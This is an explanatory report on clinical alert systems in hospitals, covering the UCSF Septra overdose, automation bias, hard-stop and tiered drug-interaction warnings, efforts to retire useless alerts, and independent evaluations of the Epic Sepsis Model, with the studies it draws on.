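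The pharmacist then received an overdose alert and dismissed it too. This is harder to explain, because the pharmacist had just asked for a dose of 160 mg, and comparing the calculated dose with that request would have exposed the error. In Lean Blog's *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes a pharmacist sharing a room the size of a motorhome with three others, with alerts appearing for the other drugs as well. The interviewer, Mark Graban, who had read the book, recalled the pharmacist reasoning that the doctor was good, so the dose must belong to some new protocol.

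If Graban's recollection is right, the pharmacist relied too little on the software and too much on a colleague. The Hospitalist concludes that the overdose went through because everyone trusted the electronic record. That explanation fits the nurse much better than the doctor and the pharmacist, who both overrode the system's warning.

### The robot

The approved order went to a $7 million robot that picks and packs drugs, and it packed the full dose. Wachter told Lean Blog that in the past, a pharmacy technician would have started pouring tablets from a jar, probably stopped about halfway, and asked the pharmacist what was going on.

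No person had a decision to make at this step, so nobody misjudged any advice. The hospital had removed a worker who might have noticed the error while doing another job. That loss would be easy to miss in the pharmacy's own statistics. In KQED's *Robots Are Now Handling Pills*, the director of UCSF's programme says the robots worked for five years with 100% accuracy, but if accuracy means filling orders as written, packing 38½ tablets for Pablo counts as accurate.

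The robots may still be safer overall. KQED cites a study in which pharmacists at a Houston medical center made almost five errors per 100,000 prescriptions, and a robot that picks the right drug every time would prevent some of those. Wachter's technician is also hypothetical, and a busy one might have counted out the tablets and assumed, as the nurse later did, that someone else had checked the dose.

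### The nurse

The nurse had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar floor. The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports that she noticed the size of the dose and thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy. She scanned the first tablet, and the screen showed that the intended dose was 39 tablets. (Accounts vary between 38½ and 39, presumably because the last tablet was to be halved.) She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then unwrapped the tablets and gave them to him.

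The nurse's reasoning was understandable. Wachter told Lean Blog that she knew a doctor and a pharmacist had approved the order, and she believed scanning the barcode would show for certain whether it was right. She also worried about looking stupid and did not feel she had permission to stop the process. Salber adds that the boy's mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before his procedure, which made the dose seem less strange.

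The nurse could have called the pharmacy, looked up the usual dose, or asked the family how many Septra tablets the boy took at home. Nothing in Wachter's interviews suggests she knew that two colleagues had already dismissed overdose warnings. Their approvals reassured her, but the warnings they had dismissed were the best reason to question the dose.

This was over-reliance with features of both forms of automation bias. The scan prompted the nurse to give the remaining tablets, and no dose warning appeared at the bedside to stop her. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* uses a missing excessive-dose warning as its example of an omission error. It also describes a case in which pharmacy staff accepted diltiazem, a heart drug, in place of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug. A nurse noticed a discrepancy in that case too, and PSQH attributes both her error and the pharmacy's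 to automation bias.

Pablo later felt numbness and tingling all over, and became anxious and slightly confused. Hours after taking the tablets, he had a major seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### Why a barcode match does not validate an order

A barcode scan at the bedside compares what the nurse is about to give with what the doctor ordered. It can catch mistakes made after the order, such as the wrong drug, the wrong patient or the wrong number of tablets, but it treats the order itself as correct. A dose check compares the order with a separate reference, such as the usual range for the patient's weight.

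| Check | What it compares | Result for Pablo's order |
|---|---|---|
| Overdose alert | The order and the usual dose | Mismatch |
| Robot | The packed tablets and the order | Match |
| Barcode scan | The tablets at the bedside and the order | Match |
| Asking the family | The order and the dose he took at home | Would have been a mismatch |

Suppose the nurse thought there was a 50% chance that the order was wrong. Since the robot had packed what the order specified, the scan would match whether the order was right or wrong. The match therefore gave her no evidence about the order, and she should still have put the chance at 50%. But in Healthcare Informatics' *An Exclusive Interview with Robert Wachter, Author of Digital Doctor* (2015), Wachter says the scan ended her concern.

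The alert was evidence of an overdose, even if most such alerts were false. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1 order in 1,000 is a serious overdose, and that the software flags 90% of serious overdoses and 5% of other orders. An alert then raises the chance of a serious overdose from 0.1% to about 1.8%. A doctor who dismisses every alert will be right about 98% of the time, which helps explain how the habit forms. But reading the dose takes only a few seconds, a small burden compared with a seizure, and in this case the size of the dose would have shown that the alert was correct.

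The barcode system also made the correct dose look like a mistake. After the first tablet, which was all Pablo needed, the screen showed that 38 more were due, so a nurse who stopped there would have left the order incomplete.

Software can also check doses at the bedside, but a nurse cannot always tell whether the check has run. Epic's *Field Safety Notice* (2024) warned hospitals about a fault that could occur after several changes to a weight-based order. A clinician could sign the order without a calculated dose, and the nurse giving the drug would then get no dose warnings. The nurse could easily conclude that the software had checked the dose and found no problem. A message saying that the software could not check the dose would prevent that misunderstanding.

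### What the hospital changed

UCSF formally reviewed how the error happened (a root cause analysis) and found numerous faults in the system, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). The hospital fired none of the staff involved and allowed Wachter to publish the case. Seegert reports that the hospital also changed its record system and internal procedures but does not list the changes, so this case cannot be used to judge which fixes worked.

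Wachter wants hospitals to review alerts one by one and remove those that people always dismiss. He also wants staff to be able to halt a process they doubt without being punished. The second proposal addresses the nurse's situation, since her suspicion was right and she needed an easy way to act on it. Removing useless alerts might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, provided the overdose alert stayed.

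In *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (UCSF, 2015), Wachter contrasts medical software with Boeing's cockpits, which pilots test for thousands of hours while engineers watch from behind them. Similar testing with doctors might have shown that people retyping a dose don't notice the unit carried over from the previous entry.

He is less confident about keeping people alert to rare errors, and says in Stanford Medicine's *Robert Wachter on the Digital Doctor* (2026) that he has almost no ideas for how to do it. He raises the possibility of occasionally inserting a wrong drug into the record, as airport security does with images of bombs, though the hospital would have to make sure the drug never reached a patient. He thinks a second AI system checking the first is a likelier long-term answer. The second system would need its own source of information about the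 right dose, or it could repeat the barcode's mistake.

### How much one incident can show

Nearly all the published details come from Wachter, who worked at the hospital and interviewed the staff after they knew the outcome. People's memories of why they clicked through a screen may change once they learn that a boy nearly died. The nurse told Wachter she had known the order was weird, but she may have felt less doubt at the time than she remembered. Retellings also introduce errors. Seegert gives the boy's age as 12 and includes the nurse among those who ignored alerts, while Wachter's interviews mention alerts only to the doctor and the pharmacist.

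The overrides look worse in hindsight, but they were wrong even on the information available then, because the staff could have found the correct dose before anyone gave the tablets. It is harder to say how careless the staff were, because that depends on how many false overdose alerts the doctor and pharmacist had seen and how often a strange order had turned out to be right.

Wachter chose the case because it was vivid. He told Healthcare Informatics that it was "so beautiful in every dimension, I couldn't have made it up," and that he probably could not have published it if the boy had died. Cases that reach the public this way are a poor guide to how often such errors happen. In an interview with AHRQ, he cited a study that attributed 6% of about 100,000 reported medication errors to technology. He thought this was probably an underestimate, partly because people may not blame technology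 when someone ignores one of dozens of alerts in a day.

The case also leaves out the errors that the same tools prevented. Books rarely describe the times a barcode scan stopped a nurse from giving a drug to the wrong patient. Wachter believes that computers have made hospitals safer overall, and said he would not go to one that lacked electronic records or barcodes. The controlled experiments by Skitka and by Lyell and colleagues are stronger evidence that automation makes people less vigilant, because they include comparison groups without the software. Pablo's case adds a plausible account of how under-reliance and over-reliance can combine on a real ward, where each person sees only part of what the software has shown to the others.

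## Changing how warnings interrupt: hard stops, severity tiers and alert removal

The doctor and the pharmacist in San Francisco each dismissed a correct overdose warning. A hospital can respond to such cases by making its most serious warnings harder to dismiss, by making them look different from the rest, or by removing the useless warnings that get staff into the habit of clicking through. All of these changes can raise the share of warnings that doctors accept, but this helps patients only if the extra warnings accepted are mostly correct, which few studies have checked.

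### The warfarin trial

Septra, the antibiotic in the San Francisco case, strengthens the effect of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, so patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, called this one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter," according to Penn Medicine, the university's health system. Penn Medicine's pharmacists already phoned doctors who ordered the two drugs together, but some doctors prescribed them anyway.

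Strom and his colleagues therefore tried a hard stop, an alert that blocks an order and that the clinician cannot dismiss at the keyboard. They began a randomized trial at two Philadelphia hospitals in August 2006 and published the results in 2010. Strom and Schinnar (2011) describe the design in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*. The researchers assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to either the new alert or the existing phone calls. Clinicians could get past the alert by phoning the pharmacy. They could override it at the keyboard only when the order was for preventing Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection in people with weak immune systems, and they did so for just seven alerts. Because clinicians could get around the block in these two ways, the researchers called it a "nearly hard stop."

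A response counted as desirable if the clinician did not order the same drug again within 10 minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 111 of 194 alerts (57%). In the comparison group, the alert would have appeared 148 times, and clinicians dropped the order in 20 of those cases (13.5%). The alert worked best in its first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the groups still differed at the end.

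The researchers also checked each month for patients whose treatment had suffered because of the alert. They found four among the 52 patients the alerts concerned, or about one in 13. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Another was critically ill and should have had the antibiotic to prevent an infection, but nobody prescribed it. The other two waited one day and three days for warfarin. The charts showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six of its planned seven months. The board had at first questioned whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group.

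The trial does not show whether the block did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to review the records of the patients who went on to receive both drugs and see what happened to them.

### How compliance can hurt the exceptions

This trial counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, even if the patient needed it. Some patients need both drugs. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year receive the combination at its two hospitals, sometimes with good reason, for instance because they have HIV.

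The wording of the alert may have made things worse. It allowed for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but not for those who urgently needed warfarin. If the patient was already on the antibiotic, the only instruction to a doctor ordering warfarin was to stop the antibiotic first. Two of the four delays were in warfarin treatment.

Suppose doctors try to order the pair for 100 patients, of whom 90 would be better off without it and 10 need both drugs. If doctors facing the hard stop drop 57% of the orders regardless of what the patient needs, they avoid about 51 dangerous combinations and withhold about 6 necessary ones. At the comparison group's rate of 13.5%, those numbers would be about 12 and 1. The hard stop multiplies both the benefit and the harm by about four, so the ratio between them, before rounding, stays at nine to one. If withholding a necessary combination is more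 than nine times as bad as allowing a dangerous one, the higher compliance leaves patients worse off.

A block improves that ratio only if orders for patients who need both drugs get through more easily than other orders. The keyboard exception made this easier for one such group the designers had anticipated, and the phone call was supposed to do the same for everyone else who needed both drugs. The trial measured compliance and delays, which don't show how many of the 111 dropped orders should have been dropped.

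Hard stops are easier to defend for drugs that almost no patient should take together. Wright, Aaron and colleagues (2018), in *Reduced Effectiveness of Interruptive Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, describe the hard stops in Brigham and Women's Hospital's old record system. One prevented doctors from ordering the antidepressant phenelzine with the stimulant dextroamphetamine, because together they can raise blood pressure dangerously. Doctors could still order warfarin with Septra if they gave a reason.

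### Severity tiers

The Brigham's old system had the three severity tiers that Slight and colleagues studied in primary care, and only the most severe warnings blocked the order. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centers that used the same service to check for drug interactions, only one of which had tiers. The two centers produced 71,350 alerts in a year.

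Wright and colleagues studied a change in the opposite direction, when the Brigham's outpatient clinics moved to a commercial record system in 2015. The same switch raised override rates in the Brigham's intensive care units. The new system still used colours and icons to label warnings by severity, but every warning now interrupted the doctor and none blocked the order.

| Warnings accepted | Center without tiers, 2004–05 | Center with tiers, 2004–05 | Brigham clinics with tiers, 2014–15 | Brigham clinics after the switch, 2015 |
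|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravest | 34% | 100% | 100% | 8.4% |
| Middle | 10% | 29% | 29.3% | 7.5% |

The 100% figures don't measure doctors' judgment, because doctors had to accept those warnings to continue. The middle row is more informative because doctors could override those warnings. They accepted about three to four times as many where there were tiers. At the center without tiers, doctors accepted 34% of the most severe warnings and 10% of the middle ones, so they already distinguished between them to some extent.

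Neither comparison isolates the effect of tiers. The two centers that Paterno and colleagues studied had different doctors and patients. (Wright and colleagues describe that study as comparing a single system before and after tiering, but it compared two sites over the same year.) The Brigham's new system also let doctors dismiss warnings in batches and no longer made them give a reason for an override.

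The new system also warned about many more trivial interactions, which doctors might sensibly have ignored. To see whether this explained the fall, Wright and colleagues compared drug pairs that triggered warnings in both systems. Doctors accepted 32% of the old warnings about warfarin with the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and 18% of the new ones. The old system blocked doctors from ordering the cholesterol drugs gemfibrozil and simvastatin together. The new one only warned them, and they accepted 1 of 27 warnings. An expert panel had decided that doctors should never combine the drugs in the most severe tier, so if the panel was right, the other 26 were cases of under-reliance. For pairs like these, a hard stop brings deference closer to what the advice deserves, because almost no patients should get both drugs.

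A tiered system depends on someone putting each warning in the right tier, which is difficult. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, a paper on how experts would rank interactions, reports no consensus on how many levels there should be or what to call them. The companies that sell the databases also lack information about individual patients, so they can only rate the risk in general. One of the experts thought an interaction should count as more severe when the doctor has an easy alternative, since there is then less reason to accept any risk.

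An alert's tier can strongly affect whether doctors comply. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined a year of outpatient and emergency prescriptions at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The hospital's review software flagged 123,914 of about 2.6 million prescriptions as irrational. Doctors held back 1% of those that triggered a reminder and 54% of those that triggered a warning, which required them to revise the prescription or write down a reason. They held back 97% of those that triggered a mandatory alert, which required a revision.

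These percentages measure compliance with the software, because its own rules defined which prescriptions were irrational. Doctors went ahead with 98% of the prescriptions flagged for treating the wrong condition, but only 32% of those flagged for the wrong dose or frequency. Tang and colleagues' figures don't establish whether doctors ignored good advice about conditions or the rules about conditions were poor.

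The overall rate also depended heavily on a single rule. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dose limits for a nasal spray in young children. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray each month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Over the year, doctors held back 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions. The hospital's overall rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May. If the 85% figure also applied in May, the rate for all other warnings that month was about 24%, so doctors had hardly changed how they treated them, and the revised limits accounted for most of the rise.

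### Sending warnings to pharmacists

A hospital can also send a warning to someone other than the prescriber. Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019), in *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, reviewed 39 studies of medication alerts, excluding hard stops to see what prescribers did when they were free to refuse. In 22 of the studies, researchers checked for prescription changes in the patient's chart as well as clicks on the alert. In those studies, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups and 62% of the advice delivered in other ways. Only seven studies covered other ways, and in four of them the alert went to a pharmacist. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only alternative that seemed to raise acceptance. The review found no such benefit from tiers, buttons for common corrections, or making prescribers give a reason for an override.

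In three studies that measured acceptance of alerts by both clicks and chart review, chart review produced rates about twice as high. In one of them, the rates were 18% by clicks and 47% by chart review. If a doctor dismisses a warning and lowers the dose an hour later, the log records an override, though the doctor may have taken the advice. But chart review can overstate the alert's influence, because the doctor may have planned to lower the dose anyway.

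Hussain and colleagues suggest that pharmacists filter out irrelevant alerts before they contact anyone, which would help separate right advice from wrong. They also suggest that prescribers find a colleague more polite than a pop-up, which could raise acceptance of good and bad advice alike. The alerts that went to pharmacists may also have been better to begin with. They covered things like antibiotic choice and doses for patients with kidney problems, and kidney warnings were among the most often correct in Nanji and colleagues' study.

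The warfarin trial is less encouraging about pharmacists. Clinicians in its comparison group, which relied on pharmacists' phone calls, dropped only 13.5% of orders. This figure probably understates what the pharmacists achieved, because calls made after 10 minutes could not have affected it.

Data from Shanghai provide more direct evidence of filtering. When a doctor there disputed a warning and a pharmacist was online, the pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the software issued the prescription. Pharmacists ruled on 1,089 disputed prescriptions in time and approved 868 of them (80%). They disapproved of 220, and doctors accepted the pharmacist's decision in 160 of those cases. Pharmacists had little time to consider each patient and reviewed only about 1% of all flagged prescriptions. But if their judgments were right, most of the disputed warnings they reviewed were wrong, and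 a hard stop would have blocked hundreds of acceptable prescriptions.

Pharmacists can suffer from alert fatigue as well, and the one in San Francisco dismissed a correct warning.

### Retiring alerts

Removing bad alerts can raise the acceptance rate even if staff respond to the remaining alerts as they did before. Suppose doctors see 100 warnings and follow 5, an acceptance rate of 5%. If the hospital deletes 50 wrong warnings and the doctors still follow the same 5, the rate doubles to 10%. *Modulators Influencing Medication Alert Acceptance*, a review of what makes staff accept alerts, includes a hospital where pharmacists' acceptance of interaction alerts rose from 4.9% to 15.6% after the hospital switched some off. The smaller number of alerts could account for much of that rise.

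Wright and colleagues avoided the problem by tracking the warnings that remained. In March 2016 the Brigham hid its least severe interaction warnings, which halved the number that interrupted doctors. Acceptance rose from 9.1% to 12.7% for the most severe warnings and from 6.9% to 9.2% for the middle tier. Doctors were probably paying a little more attention. But acceptance rose by a similar proportion in both tiers, and doctors still overrode 87% of the most severe warnings. The change was also a weak test of whether fatigue was to blame, because doctors still received warnings about allergies, doses and other matters, and the total number of warnings fell only from about 35 to 28 per 100 orders.

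In 2020, Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville ran two rounds of Clickbusters, a programme that asked its own clinicians to find the alerts that needed fixing (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022, *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support*). Vanderbilt's 419 alerts appeared a total of 488,425 times a week. About 43,000 of those appearances interrupted someone, and clinicians accepted 9% of these.

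Twenty-four participants chose alerts to work on. The process called for them to read an alert's logic, look at cases where colleagues had not accepted it, ask frequent recipients what was wrong with it, and check the medical evidence. They then discussed possible changes with clinical leaders, and the hospital tested each change before release. Participants earned points for each stage, and the winners received a "golden mouse" trophy.

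They reviewed 84 alerts, left 32 unchanged, modified 42 and turned off 10. This removed about 71,000 alerts a week, or roughly 15%, after adjusting for changes in alerts that nobody had modified. One unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness accounted for 40,813 of them. Some of the other changes probably also improved the advice. One participant narrowed an alert about bronchiolitis, a lung infection in young children, and another replaced a pop-up about high blood pressure in children with a marker beside the reading. But McCoy and colleagues reported only counts of alerts and clicks, with no measure of patient safety.

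Hackensack Meridian Health has since run its own Clickbusters programme. KLAS Research's *Clickbusters* (2025), produced with the hospital system, describes a large reduction in the burden on clinicians and lists the cost as zero. That figure presumably leaves out staff time, since Vanderbilt's organizers spent about 120 hours on preparation alone.

IU Health looked for harm when it removed alerts. According to Relias Media's *Hospital Sharply Reduces CDS Alerts to Address Clinician Concerns*, it first removed about 10 and reviewed the effects for a month with its quality and safety teams. They found no negative effects, so the hospital went on to remove up to about 30 at a time. A month is a short time to look for rare harms. If an alert prevents one serious injury a year, the hospital could remove it and see nothing wrong in 11 months out of 12.

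Measuring what the alert was supposed to change is more informative. The University of Iowa had an alert that interrupted doctors when at least two of a patient's drugs had been on hold for more than 48 hours. *Transitioning Ineffective Medications on Hold Alert from Interruptive to Noninterruptive Alert* (2025) reports that when the hospital made it a passive notice, clicks on the alert fell from 33,632 to 305 over six months. The median hold lasted 81.5 hours before the change and 85.6 hours after it, a difference that could easily be chance, and staff did not report more safety problems. The interruptions had apparently achieved little. But a few dangerously long holds would barely affect the median, and staff don't report every incident.

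The best evidence that fewer alerts can improve care comes from a randomized trial in nine Dutch intensive care units. Researchers limited drug interaction alerts to combinations they had classified in advance as high-risk in intensive care, and the units adopted the new alerts at different times. *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that patients received 12% fewer of these combinations per 1,000 drug administrations. This result is more convincing than a higher acceptance rate because it measures the drugs patients received, which deleting useless alerts would not automatically improve. It suggests that doctors responded better to the alerts that mattered. However, four of the nine units had no interaction alerts before the trial, so part of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts there. The 12% also measures combinations classified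 as high-risk, so it does not show how many injuries the change prevented.

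## The Epic Sepsis Model: deployed widely, then tested from outside

The medication warnings in earlier sections respond to an order a doctor has just entered. Sepsis alerts usually come from a model that recalculates each patient's risk many times a day, and hospitals use them to prompt staff to check for an illness they may not have suspected. Epic, the company behind UCSF's record system, supplies one such model with its software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely used machine learning model in health care. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted its first version before outside researchers tested it properly.

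Sepsis occurs when the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. At least 1.7 million people in the United States develop it each year and nearly 270,000 die, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's sepsis algorithm may have caused alert fatigue*. Its early signs include fever and a fast heart rate, which many other conditions also cause. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, doctor and researcher Karandeep Singh said that doctors are often unsure about sepsis while it is unfolding, though they can be certain afterwards.

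Early warning of sepsis is attractive because every hospital has the main treatments, antibiotics and intravenous fluids. Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour of delay to a 4% increase in mortality. But Tarabichi (2021), in *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration*, notes that when hospitals began measuring how fast they gave antibiotics for pneumonia, rushed emergency doctors made more wrong diagnoses and overused the drugs.

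### Version 1 at Michigan

Epic built version 1 from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. It is a logistic regression, which multiplies each item from the record by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine and found an AUROC of 0.63. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the hospitalizations (7%). With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18%), and 843 of those involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% and its positive predictive value 12%.

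Missing a case matters less if the doctor has already noticed it. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60% of the patients the model missed still received timely antibiotics, meaning before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Combining that figure with the study's other counts gives this breakdown:

| Patients with sepsis | Flagged | Missed | Share flagged |
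|---|---|---|---|
| Received timely antibiotics | 660 | about 1,025 | 39% |
| Did not receive timely antibiotics | 183 | about 684 | 21% |

The model was about half as likely to flag the patients whose treatment was late, the ones an alert could have helped most. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find each of the 183.

False alerts can also distress staff. Anand Habib, a doctor quoted by MedCity News (2021), described a patient whose lung disease made him breathless and raised his heart rate. The software flagged him for possible sepsis two or three times a day, and Habib thought the nurses began to wonder whether they were failing the patient. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after staff complained of too many, according to Fierce Healthcare.

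### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had set the threshold too low. In a statement that Jercich quotes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that a threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team willing to assess many patients, but that ward doctors and nurses needed a higher one. It also said each hospital has to tune the threshold before using the model.

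A threshold higher than 6 would have produced fewer false alerts, but the model would also have missed more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUROC would have stayed the same because it doesn't depend on a threshold. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, report that 6 was within the range Epic recommended, which was 5 to 8, and that Michigan's own operations committee had chosen it for its alerts.

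Epic also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients when others might have missed them. That assumes staff would still have been paying attention after dozens of false alerts. Doctors may also have suspected sepsis in some of the 183 but been slow to treat it.

Epic cited a study at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis. Such a death rate can fall even if the alerts save nobody, because staff who are looking harder for sepsis may diagnose milder cases. Dutta and colleagues raise this problem about a different study, which compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the model.

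### What counts as sepsis

Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently. Epic identified cases partly from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used criteria based on those of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and Medicare, which rely more on recorded signs of infection and organ damage. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but billing practices vary too much between hospitals for the codes to reliably show who had sepsis.

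The timing matters more than the codes for judging an alert. A model fitted to Epic's definition predicts when doctors will recognize sepsis. It has no examples of sepsis that doctors never recognized, although those are the cases where a hospital would most want an alert.

The Michigan definition isn't the only correct one either. Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 in silent mode on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, and compared three standard definitions. Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, gave 5,832 cases, the CDC's surveillance definition gave 3,881, and a definition based on Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366. At every alert threshold, the PPV was highest under Sepsis-3. The share of alerts counted as correct can therefore change with the definition, even if the model, patients and staff stay the same.

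### How a model can echo a doctor's suspicion

Version 1 used antibiotic orders as an input. Suppose a doctor sees a feverish, confused patient at 2:00 and orders antibiotics. Many past patients with sepsis had similar orders, so the new order raises the patient's score, and an alert appears at 2:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2:55. A researcher comparing the alert with the criteria would credit the model with 40 minutes' warning, even though the doctor suspected sepsis before the alert appeared.

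Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the data used to predict it. Kamran and colleagues measured its possible effect in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They looked for four signs that a doctor might already suspect sepsis: orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (a blood test that can indicate poor circulation). In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. They then calculated version 1's accuracy three times, discarding more of the later scores each time.

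| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The last row covers the alerts that could have given a doctor new information. These alerts were right 5% of the time, about as often as picking hospitalizations at random would be.

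Leakage may explain only part of the fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. Predictions made earlier in a stay are also harder, because the record contains fewer results. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, age and other background information, but no doctors' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, compared with a fall of 0.15 for Epic's model, so the lack of early information could account for more than half of the decline. The larger drop in Epic's model is consistent with it depending partly on doctors' orders.

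Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, also found late alerts when they studied version 1 in two Houston emergency departments. The model's alerts interrupted doctors and nurses in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Of the patients with these alerts, 31% had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 7.6% developed it within six hours after the alert. Among patients with both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after sepsis had begun.

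Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. Michigan Medicine takes many complicated cases, so the model may have done worse there than it would in an ordinary community hospital.

### A randomized study in which version 1 helped

MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, got a better result from the same model. Its staff first ran version 1 in silent mode in the emergency department for nine months. According to Tarabichi, who led the work, in 54% of cases the score reached the threshold before anyone gave antibiotics, which suggested that an alert could save time.

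*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) then reported a randomized study of 598 patients whose scores had crossed the threshold. The last digit of an internal ID number determined each patient's group. For 285 patients, the software placed a flag on the board that emergency staff use to track patients and notified a pharmacist. For the other 313, it recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. The flag did not interrupt staff or show the score.

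Patients in the alert group received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours in the other group. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. About the same share of patients received antibiotics in both groups, so the alerts did not seem to cause extra treatment. Within 28 days, 17 patients (6.0%) in the alert group and 31 (9.9%) in the other group died, a difference that chance could explain.

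Tarabichi's figures suggest that the model could help here, despite doing so badly at Michigan, because some of the benefit did not depend on giving doctors new information. The median time from a doctor's antibiotic order to the first dose fell from 0.7 to 0.4 hours. A pharmacist who gets an early notice can have the drug ready sooner, even if the doctor already suspects sepsis. Doctors also ordered antibiotics sooner, a median of 0.6 hours after the alert compared with 1.4, so the alert probably drew their attention to some patients as well.

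In Relias Media's *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, Singh notes that MetroHealth used the model only in the emergency department and sent one alert per patient, and he accepts that this arrangement worked. He is more skeptical of MetroHealth's silent test, in which the model missed only about 10% of cases, because he suspects the test counted scores that rose after doctors had recognized sepsis. MetroHealth also used a different outcome, which was death or at least three days in intensive care among patients with suspected infection.

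The study was small and took place in one department. Patients received both the flag and the pharmacist's involvement or neither, so the study can't separate their effects. The extra days out of hospital are harder to explain than the faster antibiotics. The correlation between antibiotic timing and days out of hospital was only −0.18, so timing accounted for about 3% of the variation in days. Tarabichi credits the staff who responded to the alert.

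### Version 2

Epic released version 2 of the model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one set of fixed weights, and Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients. According to Dutta and colleagues, the inputs still include the medicines that patients receive, so the model's predictions may still reflect what doctors already suspect.

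*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters in four health systems. Singh and Tarabichi were on the team. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, but more than 100 organizations were still using version 1.

All four systems had tuned version 2 to their own patients. To compare them fairly, the researchers found the threshold at each site that gave 60% sensitivity.

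| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| PPV per encounter | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV per prediction, next four hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |

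Version 2 beat version 1 at every site. On the same patients, version 1 had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a PPV between 7% and 14%.

A hospital can't copy its neighbour's threshold settings. A score of 30 is more than twice the threshold at Michigan but would not trigger an alert at Emory. The score also isn't a probability, so 30 does not mean a 30% chance of sepsis. MetroHealth had the best AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

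Version 2 also seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions. When Wong, Currey and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no fall under Sepsis-3 when they removed scores from after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures. But removing scores from after the first lactate order reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75, a large drop, though still far better than guessing.

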